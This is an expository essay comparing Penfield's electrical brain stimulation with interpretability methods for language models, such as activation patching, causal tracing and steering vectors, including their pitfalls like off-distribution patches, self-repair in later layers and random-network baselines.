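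They conclude that a circuit is one valid account of how the model performs a task, not the only one. A sceptic could reply that an optimiser choosing among more than 30,000 connections may assemble a subnetwork that can do the task, even if the intact model does it another way. Either way, finding a circuit that can do the task does not prove that it is the one the model uses.

Asiaee's results show how much the type of test matters. Restoring three name mover heads in a corrupted run recovered about 96% of the clean logit difference, more than the 87% that Wang and colleagues obtained with 26 heads. The figures are compatible because the three heads' saved outputs already included the effects of all the earlier heads, whereas Wang and colleagues' circuit had to compute those effects itself.

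### Tracing facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of patching called causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL retrieves facts, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. They corrupted a run by adding random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, then restored one internal state at a time and measured the probability of the right answer.

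Averaged over 1,000 facts, the noise reduced that probability by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, regained 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. Restoring it near the output also recovered some of the probability, as Meng and colleagues had expected. At the earlier site, the MLPs contributed more than attention, with a peak of 6.6 points compared with 1.6. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt.

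They tested this by rewriting the weights of a single MLP so that the model would state a different fact. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm that the MLP stored the fact. But *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that causal tracing did not predict where an edit would succeed. For 652 facts in another model, GPT-J, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. At the layer that researchers usually edit, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit.

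Later work has supported the sites more than this use of them. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same early and late sites in all four models it examines, though retrieval is more spread out in models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. Hase and colleagues' result means that a site where restoring works may not be the best site for a different intervention. Penfield's speech maps had a similar limit, since patients could permanently lose some of the tissue where stimulation interrupted speech and still recover.

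### How the corruption and the metric change the answer

Meng and colleagues corrupted their prompts by adding noise, whereas Wang and colleagues substituted other names. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on both studies' tasks and found that the choice of method can change the conclusion. On the factual recall task, the peak effect in the middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with substitution.

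Zhang and Nanda compared substitution with noise on the indirect-object task. In clean runs, the name mover heads gave the correct name 58% of their attention on average. After substitution, the heads behaved normally but attended to the other name. After noise, they divided their attention between the two names, 26% to 21%. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then had a normalised effect of 1.04 with substitution but only 0.49 with noise. Noise seems to damage the mechanism as well as remove the information, which may explain the difference. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend substitution where possible.

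The choice of metric also affects which heads patching detects. Wang and colleagues had found two negative name mover heads, which lower the score of the right name. Zhang and Nanda missed one of them when they measured probability instead of logit difference. The corrupted run gave the right name a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which for negative effects meant about −0.027 or lower, and the missed head's effect was −0.022. Both heads showed up clearly with logit difference, which has no such floor.

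Logit difference also ignores components that raise the scores of both names equally, which is useful for studying how the model chooses between them. For the same reason, it would miss a patch that made the model output something other than either name.

Meng and colleagues patched several neighbouring MLP layers at once. When Zhang and Nanda repeated this with windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the same layers' separate effects. A strong effect from a group of layers therefore does not show that any one of them has a strong effect alone. Penfield had less control over how much he stimulated at once, because raising the current also spread it to more tissue.

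### How steering works

To steer a model, researchers need a vector that stands for the change they want. They often make it as in the aphasia experiment, by subtracting the average activations for one set of examples from those for a contrasting set. For polite and rude replies, at a given layer:

v = average activation for polite replies − average activation for rude replies

Whatever the two sets have in common largely cancels out. The researchers then run the model on a new prompt and add the vector to the activation h at the chosen layer:

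h′ = h + αv

The number α (alpha) sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α steers the model the opposite way. Suppose an activation has only two numbers and averages (3, 1) for polite replies and (1, 1) for rude ones. Then v = (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0). If a new prompt produces h = (0, 4) and α is 1.5, the steered activation is h + αv = (3, 4). The second number stays the same because its average was the same for polite and rude replies.

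The vector contains every average difference between the two sets, including unintended ones. If the polite replies are also longer, adding v may make the model's answers longer as well as more polite.

The strength α of the added vector v has to suit the size of the activation h. Most transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each module reads it, so a large αv shrinks the contribution of h. Suppose h and v are at right angles and equally long. After rescaling, h's part is 71% of its original size when α is 1, but only 10% when α is 10. The later layers then receive almost the same input whatever the prompt was. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments that multiplied a feature's strength by as much as 15, which could easily produce an off-distribution state.

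The layer where researchers add the vector matters because every later layer receives the altered residual stream. Many layers can build on or counteract a vector added early. A vector added near the end mostly changes the scores of particular words, because few computations remain. A direction that stands for politeness in one layer may also stand for something else in another. Researchers therefore usually add a vector at the layer it came from, after trying several layers and strengths.

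Steering is not reliable across prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which Tan and colleagues made vectors for many behaviours and tested them on two chat models, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. The effect varied greatly between inputs, and on a significant share of them it was the opposite of what they intended. This was partly because the models favoured particular answers, such as "A" over "B", even though the training examples were balanced. The effect was also smaller when the prompt contained extra instructions for or against the behaviour.

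The behaviours that were hard to steer in one model tended to be hard to steer in the other, so much of the difficulty seems to come from the behaviours or the examples rather than from either model. As with patching, an average can hide failures. If a vector raises a behaviour by 2 points on 70 prompts and lowers it by 2 points on 30, the average is still a gain of 0.8 points.

### From a patch to a dose

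A patch can be written as a special case of steering. Let v be the clean activation minus the corrupted one, and add it to the corrupted activation with α = 1:

h(corrupted) + 1 × [h(clean) − h(corrupted)] = h(clean)

Setting α = 0.5 moves the activation halfway from its corrupted value to its clean one. Setting α = 2 moves it past the clean value by the full difference between the two, to a value that no input may ever have produced. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) uses such clean–corrupted differences from individual attention heads in dose experiments on the indirect-object task.

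Even at α = 1, only the replaced part is certain to be in a state the network reaches on its own. The rest of the network is still processing the other prompt, so the combination may be new. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a tiny network in which swapping one internal value creates a state that no input could produce.

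### The electrode, the patch and the steering vector

None of the published comparisons with neuroscience sets Penfield's electrode against these methods part by part. The main differences are as follows:

| | Penfield's electrode | Activation patch | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | A point on the exposed cortex | A component and a position in the text | A layer and one or more positions |
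| What it introduces | Electric current | An activation from another run | A vector, usually averaged from many runs |
| Strength | Adjustable | Fixed by the saved activation | Adjustable |
| Existing activity | Continues, but the current may disrupt it | Replaced at the site | Kept, with the vector added |
| Control | No current, or a neighbouring point | The clean and corrupted runs | No vector, or a random one |
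| Usual readout | A movement, a report or an interruption | The scores of two possible answers | The text that the model writes |

A steering vector resembles Penfield's electrode in the most important ways. Both add to activity already under way, and the experimenter can start with a weak intervention and increase it until it has an effect. If the intervention is too strong, it causes general disruption, either a seizure in the patient or garbled text from the model.

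Penfield used the same kind of electrical pulses to find the thumb and the tongue, and the response depended on where he applied them. Unlike this current, a steering vector has content, because researchers build it to represent something such as politeness. They can get different effects at the same site by changing the vector. This makes concept injection possible, where researchers add the vector for a known concept and ask the model to report what it detects. The closest equivalent of Penfield's current would be a random vector of fixed length, added at one site after another.

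Penfield had no equivalent of patching. He would have had to record the exact state of an area of cortex while the patient looked at a picture of a dog, then reproduce that state in the same area while the patient looked at a cat. If the patient then said "dog", Penfield would have learned that this tissue carried the identity of the animal. Stimulating the tissue while the patient tried to name the cat could only have shown him that the current interfered with the answer.

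### Places and directions

A map of the cortex links each response to a location. The nearest equivalent of a location in a network would be an individual neuron, but neurons often respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that activates for both cats and cars. Many researchers therefore look for concepts in directions, which are patterns of activity across many neurons.

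A layer has far more usable directions than neurons, because in hundreds of dimensions a vast number of directions can be nearly at right angles to each other. A network can therefore store many concepts in the same neurons with only slight interference, which Bereska and Gavves call superposition. Cortical maps can also overlap, as Penfield's did for the hand and mouth, but he could not separate the overlapping functions by changing the direction of his stimulus. A researcher who steers a network can try to change one concept without changing others in the same layer.

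*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how patching along a direction can change the answer even if the network does not use that direction to represent the concept. Suppose that an activation has two numbers. The first is +1 for "Mary" and −1 for "John", but no later layer uses it. The second affects the answer, but it is always 0 in ordinary runs. A researcher takes the activation for "John", (−1, 0), and patches it along the diagonal with the value for "Mary". The result is (0, 1). The second number has changed, so the answer may change too. This makes the diagonal look like the network's representation of the name, although in ordinary runs the only number that can affect the answer carries no information about names.

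The error comes from combining two unrelated directions in a single patch. An experimenter can check for it by patching the two numbers separately. Replacing the first changes nothing downstream, and replacing the second has no effect because it is 0 for both names.

### Access and exact repeats

Penfield could stimulate only patients who needed brain surgery, and only the cortex that their treatment required him to expose. A researcher with a network's weights can intervene on any activation. Zhang, Geng and colleagues, for example, considered 3,574 combinations of an attention head and a position when they searched for the missing parts of the indirect-object circuit.

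A search on this scale can produce false discoveries. If a researcher tests all 144 heads in GPT-2 small and accepts any result that would arise by chance 5% of the time, about seven useless heads should pass. Asiaee recommends reporting results with a stricter standard that accounts for the number of tests. Penfield tested fewer sites, but his maps were also selective because they left out the points where nothing happened.

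Repeating a test is also much easier in a network. Penfield stimulated some points twice to see if the response recurred, but the second test was never quite the same. The patient might be more tired, or the first stimulation might have left abnormal discharges behind. In a network, the same input and intervention give the same scores every time, as Asiaee points out. The output text can differ only if its words are sampled at random, and researchers can reproduce that sampling too.

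The remaining uncertainty is about other prompts. Asiaee's most efficient method needed 102 pairs of prompts to establish with 95% confidence that restoring 13 heads recovers at least 90% of the logit difference on average. This conclusion applies only to GPT-2 small and to sentences built in the same way. Another model may perform the task differently, just as one patient's hand area may lie a centimetre from where another's does.

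### What the experimenter can see

Penfield could observe a movement, hear a report or notice that the patient had stopped speaking. A language model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, about 50,000 of them in GPT-2, at every position in the text. Researchers can therefore measure changes that they did not anticipate. One measure is the KL divergence, which compares two complete probability distributions:

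KL = sum over all tokens of p × log(p ÷ q)

Here p is a token's probability in the clean run and q is its probability in the patched run. The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* applies this measure at positions other than the answer, to see whether a patch has changed predictions unrelated to the task.

The scores also show effects too weak to change what the model writes. Suppose a model is about to answer "yes", with a logit 2 points higher than that of "no", and each unit of α reduces the lead by 0.5. If the model always writes the likelier word, it will answer "yes" until α passes 4. At α = 2, though, the lead has halved, and "yes" has gone from about 7 times as likely as "no" to less than 3 times. When Penfield used half the current needed for a visible movement, he could not tell the point from a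 silent site. Modern surgeons can detect some weak responses by recording from the muscles.

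## Does an effect show what the stimulated part does?

When the current stopped a patient from naming a picture, Penfield could conclude that stimulating that point interfered with naming, but not yet that the tissue under the electrode is normally used to find words. The current might have acted on tissue elsewhere, or forced the cells into an unnatural pattern of activity. And if the patient named the picture without trouble during stimulation, the tissue might still contribute to naming. Researchers who intervene in a neural network face versions of all three problems.

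### The gold-standard debate

Surgeons often call stimulation the gold standard for mapping brain function. Borchers, Himmelbach and colleagues (2012) questioned that label in *Direct electrical stimulation of human cortex*, and Desmurget, Song and colleagues (2013) defended the method in *Re-establishing the merits of electrical brain stimulation*. *Standardized Localization of Intraoperative Direct Electrical Stimulation Sites in Awake Brain Surgery* still uses the label, but acknowledges that the mechanism behind the effects is poorly understood. In *Electrical Stimulation Mapping of the Brain*, Ritaccio, Brunner and Schalk point out that the evidence for stimulation's value in surgery comes largely from small retrospective studies, and that surgeons have mostly inherited their protocols and never standardised them.

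"Gold standard" can mean the best available guide to where a surgeon should cut, or it can mean proof of what a piece of tissue does. Arguments for the first meaning don't establish the second. For example, *What Direct Electrostimulation of the Brain Taught Us About the Human Connectome* cites a comparison with transcranial magnetic stimulation, which stimulates the brain through the skull, as confirmation that direct stimulation remains the gold standard. The magnetic method had a sensitivity of 81.6% and a specificity of 59.6% for mapping language before an operation. But these percentages measure agreement with direct stimulation, whose results are assumed to be right, so they cannot show that direct stimulation is right.

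### How far the current spreads

Some evidence suggests that the effects of stimulation stay fairly local. The same paper on the connectome notes that at fewer than 200 pulses per second, inhibition in the brain seems to stop the activity from travelling beyond the first synapse, the junction between one nerve cell and the next. Penfield used only 50 to 60 pulses per second. *Segregation of Lexical and Sub-Lexical Reading Processes in the Left Perisylvian Cortex*, a study of reading, reports that surgeons often saw strikingly different effects when they moved the electrode by 1 cm.

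In *Linking Electrical Stimulation of Human Primary Visual Cortex*, Winawer and Parvizi (2016) found a way to estimate the area that stimulation affects. The primary visual cortex contains a map of the visual field, so each small patch responds to light from one place. Stimulating a patch makes the patient see a phosphene, a spot or flash of light that isn't there. They studied five sites in four patients with implanted electrodes. At each site, they recorded which part of the visual field the tissue responded to. Then they stimulated the site, and the patient drew the outline of the phosphene on a screen.

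At four of the five sites, the phosphene appeared where the recordings predicted. The fifth site represented the centre of gaze, where the responsive region is too small to measure accurately. Winawer and Parvizi projected each phosphene's outline back onto the patient's map of the visual cortex to find the area of cortex that would normally respond to light of that shape. This area grew with the electric charge and spread well beyond the electrode, up to about 1 cm² at the settings clinicians ordinarily use.

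The size of a phosphene was a poor guide to how much tissue the current had affected. With the same charge, some phosphenes covered about 1,000 times as much of the visual field as others, yet the current had affected similar areas of cortex. The visual cortex devotes far more tissue to the centre of gaze than to the edges, so a square centimetre of it can represent a tiny spot or a large region. Penfield would have had the same difficulty comparing a tingle in one fingertip with a tingle down a whole leg.

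The estimate of 1 cm² is based on what patients saw, so it covers only the part of the visual cortex that contributed to the sensation. Winawer and Parvizi note that the discharges also travel to other brain areas, and that patients need those areas to judge and describe what they see. The close match between the stimulated site and the phosphene therefore doesn't show whether activity in the primary visual cortex is enough for someone to see anything.

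Belkhir, Garcea and colleagues (2026), in *Causal parametric language mapping with electrical stimulation during awake neurosurgery*, looked for signs that the effect of stimulation spreads by measuring how quickly patients answered. They analysed 2,236 picture-naming trials from 19 patients during surgery, 867 of them with stimulation. Even when patients named the picture correctly, they were slower if the stimulated point was close to one where stimulation had caused an error. They were also slower if nerve fibres strongly connected the two points. Within a single patient, the connections predicted the delay better than distance did, and distance added nothing to the prediction once the connections were accounted for.

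If moving the electrode 1 cm makes a striking difference, the location clearly matters, but it may matter because the two neighbouring points connect to different places. This weakens the argument that the effect shows what the stimulated part does. Even if the activity stopped at the first synapse, that wouldn't confine the effect to the stimulated area, since a single nerve fibre can run from one lobe of the brain to another.

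Belkhir and colleagues learned more about what a region contributes by varying when the current started. To name a picture, a person has to retrieve the word and then plan the sounds. Stimulating regions at the back of the temporal lobe and the lower parietal lobe, which help retrieve words, delayed correct answers most when the current came early. Stimulating the regions that control speech movements delayed them most when the current came late. The researchers also recorded brain activity in a separate group of 11 patients while they named pictures. In these patients, the regions where late stimulation had been most disruptive tended to reach their peak activity later, although the relationship was loose (timing in one group explained 28% of the variation in the other).

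A general slowing of the patient would not produce this pattern. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role, and this is the kind of evidence they ask for, because it rests on a prediction about when an effect should appear. It does not show how much of the delay arises at the stimulated point and how much in the regions connected to it.

### Following an effect through a network

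A patch changes exactly the values the experimenter chooses, whereas an electrical current leaks into neighbouring tissue. The patch's effects do spread to later layers, which take the altered residual stream as input, but the experimenter can measure all of them.

She can also block them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, distinguish the total effect of changing a component from its direct effect. For the total effect, the experimenter changes the component and lets everything downstream respond. For the direct effect, she changes it but holds every other component at the value it had in the original run:

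total effect = output with the component changed and the rest free to respond − original output

direct effect = output with the component changed and the rest held fixed − original output

Suppose an attention layer adds 2 points to the score for "baseball", and a later MLP responds to that layer by adding 1 more. Removing the attention layer has a direct effect of −2 and a total effect of −3. A surgeon cannot separate these effects because she cannot keep the rest of the brain's activity fixed while one region changes.

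Even with these two exact numbers, the layer's role is unclear. The attention layer might have retrieved the fact that a player's sport is baseball, passed on a fact that an earlier layer retrieved, or just raised the scores of all sports. McGrath and colleagues say that interpretability researchers are in almost the reverse of the usual position in causal research, because they know the complete causal structure, including every parameter, but the parameters have no obvious meaning.

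Tracing effects step by step can also mislead, because A can affect B and B can affect C without A affecting C. Mueller borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and therefore survives. He ducks because of the boulder and survives because he ducks, but he would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, one component of a network can strongly influence a second, and the second can strongly influence the answer, even though changing the first doesn't change the answer.

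A researcher who keeps only the components that change the final answer will therefore miss some of the intermediate steps. Mueller gives an example from Pythia 70M, a small language model that can continue a numbered list. An earlier analysis had found a component in one of its layers that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that fed into it. Mueller found the earlier steps by measuring effects on that component's activation instead of on the model's answer. Some components detected particular numbers, later ones detected runs of numbers, and even later ones detected increasing runs.

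This gives much better evidence of what the component does than the change in the answer alone, but the number of components grows quickly. Mueller's search also found components that respond to numbers inside citations, which may reflect the sampled texts more than how the model counts.

### States that don't occur naturally

Electric pulses drive a large group of nerve cells together, in a rhythm that the surgeon chose. The cells' response is probably different from what they do when the patient talks normally. In activation patching, replacing only part of an activation can create a combination of values that the network never produces, although the method seems safer because the inserted values come from the network itself.

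Grant and colleagues prove this with a circle. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and that all the activations for one kind of input lie within distance r of a centre point. Measured from the centre, one of them is (r, 0) and another is (0, r). Both lie on the edge of the circle. Now patch the first number of the first activation into the second activation. The result is (r, r), and by Pythagoras its distance from the centre is:

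√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r

The patched activation lies 41% further out than any natural one, although each of its two values is ordinary. Grant and colleagues show that for almost any shape the natural activations form, patching enough pairs must eventually produce an activation outside it. The exception is a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes, because it contains every combination of the values it allows for each coordinate.

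They also checked three methods commonly used on language models. The first adds the difference between two average activations, as in steering. The second rebuilds activations with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each activation as a sum of a few features. The third, distributed alignment search, learns which directions in the activations carry a chosen variable and patches only those. All three produced activations that differed measurably from natural ones. Grant and colleagues caution that this does not make the methods' results wrong. The difference matters only if it affects the researcher's claim.

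Some differences are harmless. If the next layer computes 2 × (first number) + 0 × (second number), a patch can send the second number far outside its usual range without changing the result. In general, adding a vector v to an activation h has no effect on a layer with weights W if Wv = 0, since then W(h + v) = Wh. If only a number's sign matters, changing it from 2 to 9 doesn't affect the answer, even if 9 never normally occurs.

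Grant and colleagues call other differences pernicious, because they can bring into play parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs. They illustrate this with a tiny network that sorts inputs into class A and class B. Its activations have four numbers:

| | Natural activations |
|---|---|
| Class A | (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| Class B | (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) |

Three units read these numbers, and the network answers "A" if their sum is above zero. Two of the units recognise the natural class A activations, one each. The third unit computes:

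first + second − third − fourth, or 0 if the result is negative

For all four natural activations, the third unit gives 0. It plays no part in how the network normally recognises anything.

A researcher now makes a steering vector by subtracting the average for class B from the average for class A, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B activation produces (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The first two units stay at 0, but the third gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, so the answer changes to "A". The vector changed the answer only by activating a unit that the network never uses, even though the experiment looks like a success. Adding the same vector to the second class B activation also changes the answer to "A", with an identical readout, but this time through a unit that detects class A.

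The patch can also have effects that appear only in certain contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third possible answer, "C", and a number that represents context. With the patch, the network answers "A" when the context number is below 0.75 and "C" when it is above. Without the patch, no value below 1 would produce "C". A researcher who tested only low values would have declared the patch safe. She would have to test every context to rule out such effects, and Grant and colleagues accept that this is infeasible.

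The diagonal patch in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* works in a similar way. It changes a number that is always 0 in ordinary runs but can affect the answer. Grant and colleagues point out that any such patch takes the network outside its natural range, because the number never varies naturally. Before concluding that a direction represents a name, researchers can check whether the activations after the patch resemble any that the network ordinarily produces for that name.

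### Keeping the patch close to natural states

Grant and colleagues' remedy is to build that check into the search for the right directions. For each patch, they collect natural activations that already have the values the patch should produce, and average them. If h* is this average and ĥ is the patched activation, they add a penalty to the search:

penalty = ½ × (distance between ĥ and h*)² − ½ × (cosine of the angle between ĥ and h*)

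The penalty is smallest when the patched activation is close to the natural average and points the same way. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the gap between patched and natural activations while the patches still produced the intended answers. In a simpler artificial task, Grant and colleagues used the penalty alone, restricted to the directions that mattered. The gap fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and patches produced the intended answer at least as often (99.9% compared with 99.7%). The directions found this way also worked better on a group of classes left out of the search.

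The improvement on new classes is the best reason to take the problem seriously, since it suggests that unnatural patches had been hiding real errors. But a smaller gap only lowers the risk, because even a slight departure from the natural range can activate a unit that was inactive. Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones, and they tested the restricted penalty only on artificial tasks.

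Neurosurgeons have nothing similar, because they cannot shape the current to imitate natural activity. The nearest equivalent is perhaps Winawer and Parvizi's comparison of phosphenes with recordings, which showed that stimulation produced a sensation in the same place as natural activity would. The comparison did not show that the activity produced by stimulation was natural, and a patient who sees a bare flash of light is probably not in the same state as one looking at a lamp.

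### Testing the method on an untrained network

Researchers may also read too much into a patch that changes the answer because they have nothing to compare it with. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of its brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs under the standard analysis of the time. That analysis tested many points without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

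*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar demonstration with BERT, a language model. The researchers gave it random weights, so that it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Many patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, at the 5% significance level. A probe also predicted the sentiment with some success. A correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations, but the probe's success is harder to dismiss, because a random network still turns different words into different vectors. A probe can therefore detect words such as "terrible" even though the network does nothing with them.

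The paper's recommended safeguard is to run the whole analysis again on copies of the network with random weights. If the effect in the trained network is larger than in all of B random copies, the chance of that happening by luck is:

p = 1 ÷ (B + 1)

With 20 copies, p is 1 ÷ 21, or about 0.048. Researchers can choose other comparisons to suit the claim. Randomising one block of layers tests whether the result depends on that block, and testing a partly trained version of the network shows whether the effect appeared during training. These comparisons are easy to run on a network, but surgeons could not make them because they have no untrained adult brains to compare with.

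Causal methods also need to be tested on random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which methods for matching a network to a hypothesised algorithm found a match in random networks too. In almost any network, a flexible enough matching procedure can find directions that give the predicted answers when patched.

One objection is that these are faults of particular methods, which better methods will fix. The paper replies that most fixes so far have been statistical, such as random baselines, and that researchers introduced them one method at a time. Another objection is that a network implements one particular algorithm, and the job is to find it. The paper accepts this as a possible aim but replies that the evidence must then single out that algorithm, and it often fits several. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't always help, because many incompatible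 circuits can be both accurate and as small as possible.

The second reply seems stronger. Researchers can easily add copies of the network with random weights to an experiment, but these only show that training produced the effect. The steering vector in Grant and colleagues' example would probably have passed this test, since few random copies would have changed their answer in the same way. The test could not have shown that the change went through a unit the network doesn't use.

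### What a silent site means

Stimulating a site often has no effect. In *Intrinsic network architecture predicts the effects elicited by intracranial electrical stimulation*, Fox, Baek and colleagues (2020) measured how often this happens across the cortex. Over ten years, one neurologist at Stanford stimulated 1,537 sites in 67 patients with epilepsy, leaving out sites that showed epileptic activity. The patients rested during the tests and reported any change in their body or experience. If nothing happened, the neurologist raised the current in steps to the highest safe level before classing the site as silent.

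In all, 62.7% of the sites were silent. Fox and colleagues assigned each one to one of seven large networks, which are groups of brain regions whose activity rises and falls together:

| Network | Sites | Sites with a response | Mean current that produced a response (mA) | Mean highest current at silent sites (mA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somatomotor (movement and touch) | 291 | 54.6% | 4.72 | 6.67 |
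| Visual | 182 | 51.7% | 4.16 | 6.72 |
| Salience | 210 | 49.5% | 4.97 | 6.32 |
| Dorsal attention | 71 | 39.4% | 5.50 | 7.95 |
| Frontoparietal | 169 | 32.0% | 4.41 | 6.62 |
| Limbic | 195 | 24.1% | 4.41 | 5.82 |
| Default | 419 | 20.8% | 4.88 | 6.61 |

Neuroscientists can arrange the cortex on a scale from regions that handle one sense or movement to regions that combine many kinds of information. The response rates of the seven networks followed this scale closely, with a correlation of 0.96. The effects also became more varied and complex towards the far end, where the default network lies. That network is most active when people let their minds wander or remember their past.

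Weak current doesn't seem to explain why most of the silent sites produced no effect. In every network, silent sites received more current on average than responsive sites had needed. Some silent sites might still need more current than is safe, as Gordon and colleagues suspect of the zone between the hand and face areas. But it would be odd for so many default network sites to have high thresholds when the ones that responded needed only slightly more current than the average for all responsive sites (4.88 mA compared with 4.68 mA).

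The four fifths of the default network where stimulation had no effect may still have functions. Fox and colleagues' patients were resting, and many functions cannot be detected in a resting patient. Activity in the motor cortex reaches the muscles, so stimulating it can move a hand at any time. But if a region helps retrieve the names of pictures, the patient has to be naming pictures for stimulation to reveal its role, which it does by interrupting the task, as in Penfield's naming test.

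The same is true of a network. The name mover heads in GPT-2 small copy a name from earlier in the sentence. If a researcher disabled them while the model read a recipe, she would probably see little change, and she would learn nothing from that about what they do with names such as Mary and John.

### Effects too small to cause an error

Even when the patient is doing a task, a site can look silent because the readout is too coarse. In Belkhir and colleagues' study, patients made errors on 14.1% of trials with stimulation and 7.7% of those without. After allowing for errors that patients would have made anyway, the researchers estimate that stimulation caused an error on only about 7% of trials. They cite an influential earlier study in which 129 of 186 patients (69%) had no point in the exposed part of the temporal lobe where stimulation disrupted naming. The temporal lobe has a large part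 in language, so the exposed tissue was probably involved in at least some of those patients.

Surgeons usually take a correct answer to mean that the site is not involved. The delays Belkhir and colleagues measured suggest that this discards information. Across all the sites, correct answers came 38 milliseconds later for each extra 100 milliseconds of stimulation. In the areas that plan and control speech sounds, the delay was close to the full 100 milliseconds, as if the patient had to wait for the current to stop. In one part of the temporal lobe that helps retrieve words, it was only 21 milliseconds.

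Belkhir and colleagues attribute the difference to how much other regions can help. A person can say only one sound at a time, and a small area controls the process, so blocking that area interrupts speech. Word retrieval draws on many regions on both sides of the brain, so the others can continue when the current disrupts one.

Slow answers may have lengthened the stimulation, rather than the other way round, because surgeons often switch off the current when the patient begins to answer. Belkhir and colleagues reply that this habit would not make the delay differ from region to region. They add that at the most sensitive spot in the speech area, 35% of correct answers began after the surgeon had stopped the current. These are good reasons to think that stimulation causes some of the delay, but the figures may be too high. An experiment that fixed the length of the current in advance would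 settle the question.

If the delays are real, more sites are involved in naming than the errors reveal. That doesn't mean a surgeon should spare all of them. Belkhir and colleagues still want errors to take priority in the operating room, and nobody has yet shown that patients do better when surgeons also consider the delays.

### When another component takes over

A component's contribution to a neural network can be hidden in a similar way. McGrath and colleagues studied a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They disabled one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with its output from other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though the damage would be expected to upset later layers too and make the total effect at least as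 large.

Later layers were compensating for the loss. When McGrath and colleagues disabled the attention module in layer 18, the one in layer 20 contributed much more than usual to the right answer. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the highest-scoring word, lowered it less once the attention layer had stopped promoting that word. In the middle layers, where self-repair was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. At that rate, disabling a layer that directly contributes 2 points would lower the final score by only about 0.6.

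An output that doesn't change can therefore mean two very different things. McGrath and colleagues show this with a pair of toy systems. In both, the output is the sum of a component and a later part that responds to it. Suppose the component's value is 5:

| | Output before | Output after removing the component | What the later part does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-repair | 5 + 0 = 5 | 0 + 5 = 5 | Supplies the 5 only when it is missing |
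| Erasure | 5 − 5 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | Always cancels the component |

Removing the component has no total effect in either system. In the first, the output normally depends on the component but a backup compensates for its removal, while in the second the component never influenced the output. A researcher can tell the two systems apart only by examining the later part.

Wang and colleagues had seen backup heads in GPT-2 small and suspected that they came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any of them. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout and still compensated for damage, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation, and they don't know what is. The compensation happens within a single run, as later layers respond to a different input. The model's weights stay the same, so this differs from a patient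 adapting to damage over days of recovery.

Mueller distinguishes two kinds of backup with another example from philosophy, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. In the first kind, called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. Self-repair is a case of preemption, and a researcher can find the backup by disabling the first component and searching again. In the second kind, called overdetermination, both rocks hit at the same moment, and removing either one makes no difference. The researcher then has no first component to disable and nothing to indicate where to look.

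In 2024, Mueller noted that nobody had yet found a clear case in a large language model of simultaneous overdetermination, where two causes act at once and either would be enough to produce the effect. Components that do similar work usually add to one another's effects, so removing one changes the output at least slightly. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* found two almost separate subnetworks that could each perform the indirect-object task, but removing either one reduced the model to chance, so neither could stand in for the other. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats overdetermination as the main reason causal methods can yield several incompatible explanations. That may prove right, but so far there is much better evidence for backups that take over when another component is removed than for causes that are fully redundant from the start.

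Mueller objects that the components missing from a simpler account may not be random, because some kinds of function may have more backups than others. Fox and colleagues' results suggest how such gaps could look in a brain, since a map of the responses they found would show a great deal of movement and vision but very little memory or reflection.

Mueller advises researchers not only to disable components but also to strongly activate a component when it is normally inactive and see whether the behaviour appears. This can reveal a cause that has a backup, just as Penfield could move a resting hand. But forcing an inactive component to a high value can easily create an unnatural state. Researchers should therefore compare the forced activations with natural ones, or they may identify a false cause.

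### What full access removes and what it leaves

A researcher with access to the whole network can confine an intervention to one component, record everything that follows, and hold the later layers fixed to see what the component does alone. She can also check whether a patched activation lies outside the natural range, and whether a component that seemed useless had a backup. Penfield could do none of this, and surgeons today can do only a little of it, with recordings from a limited number of electrodes.

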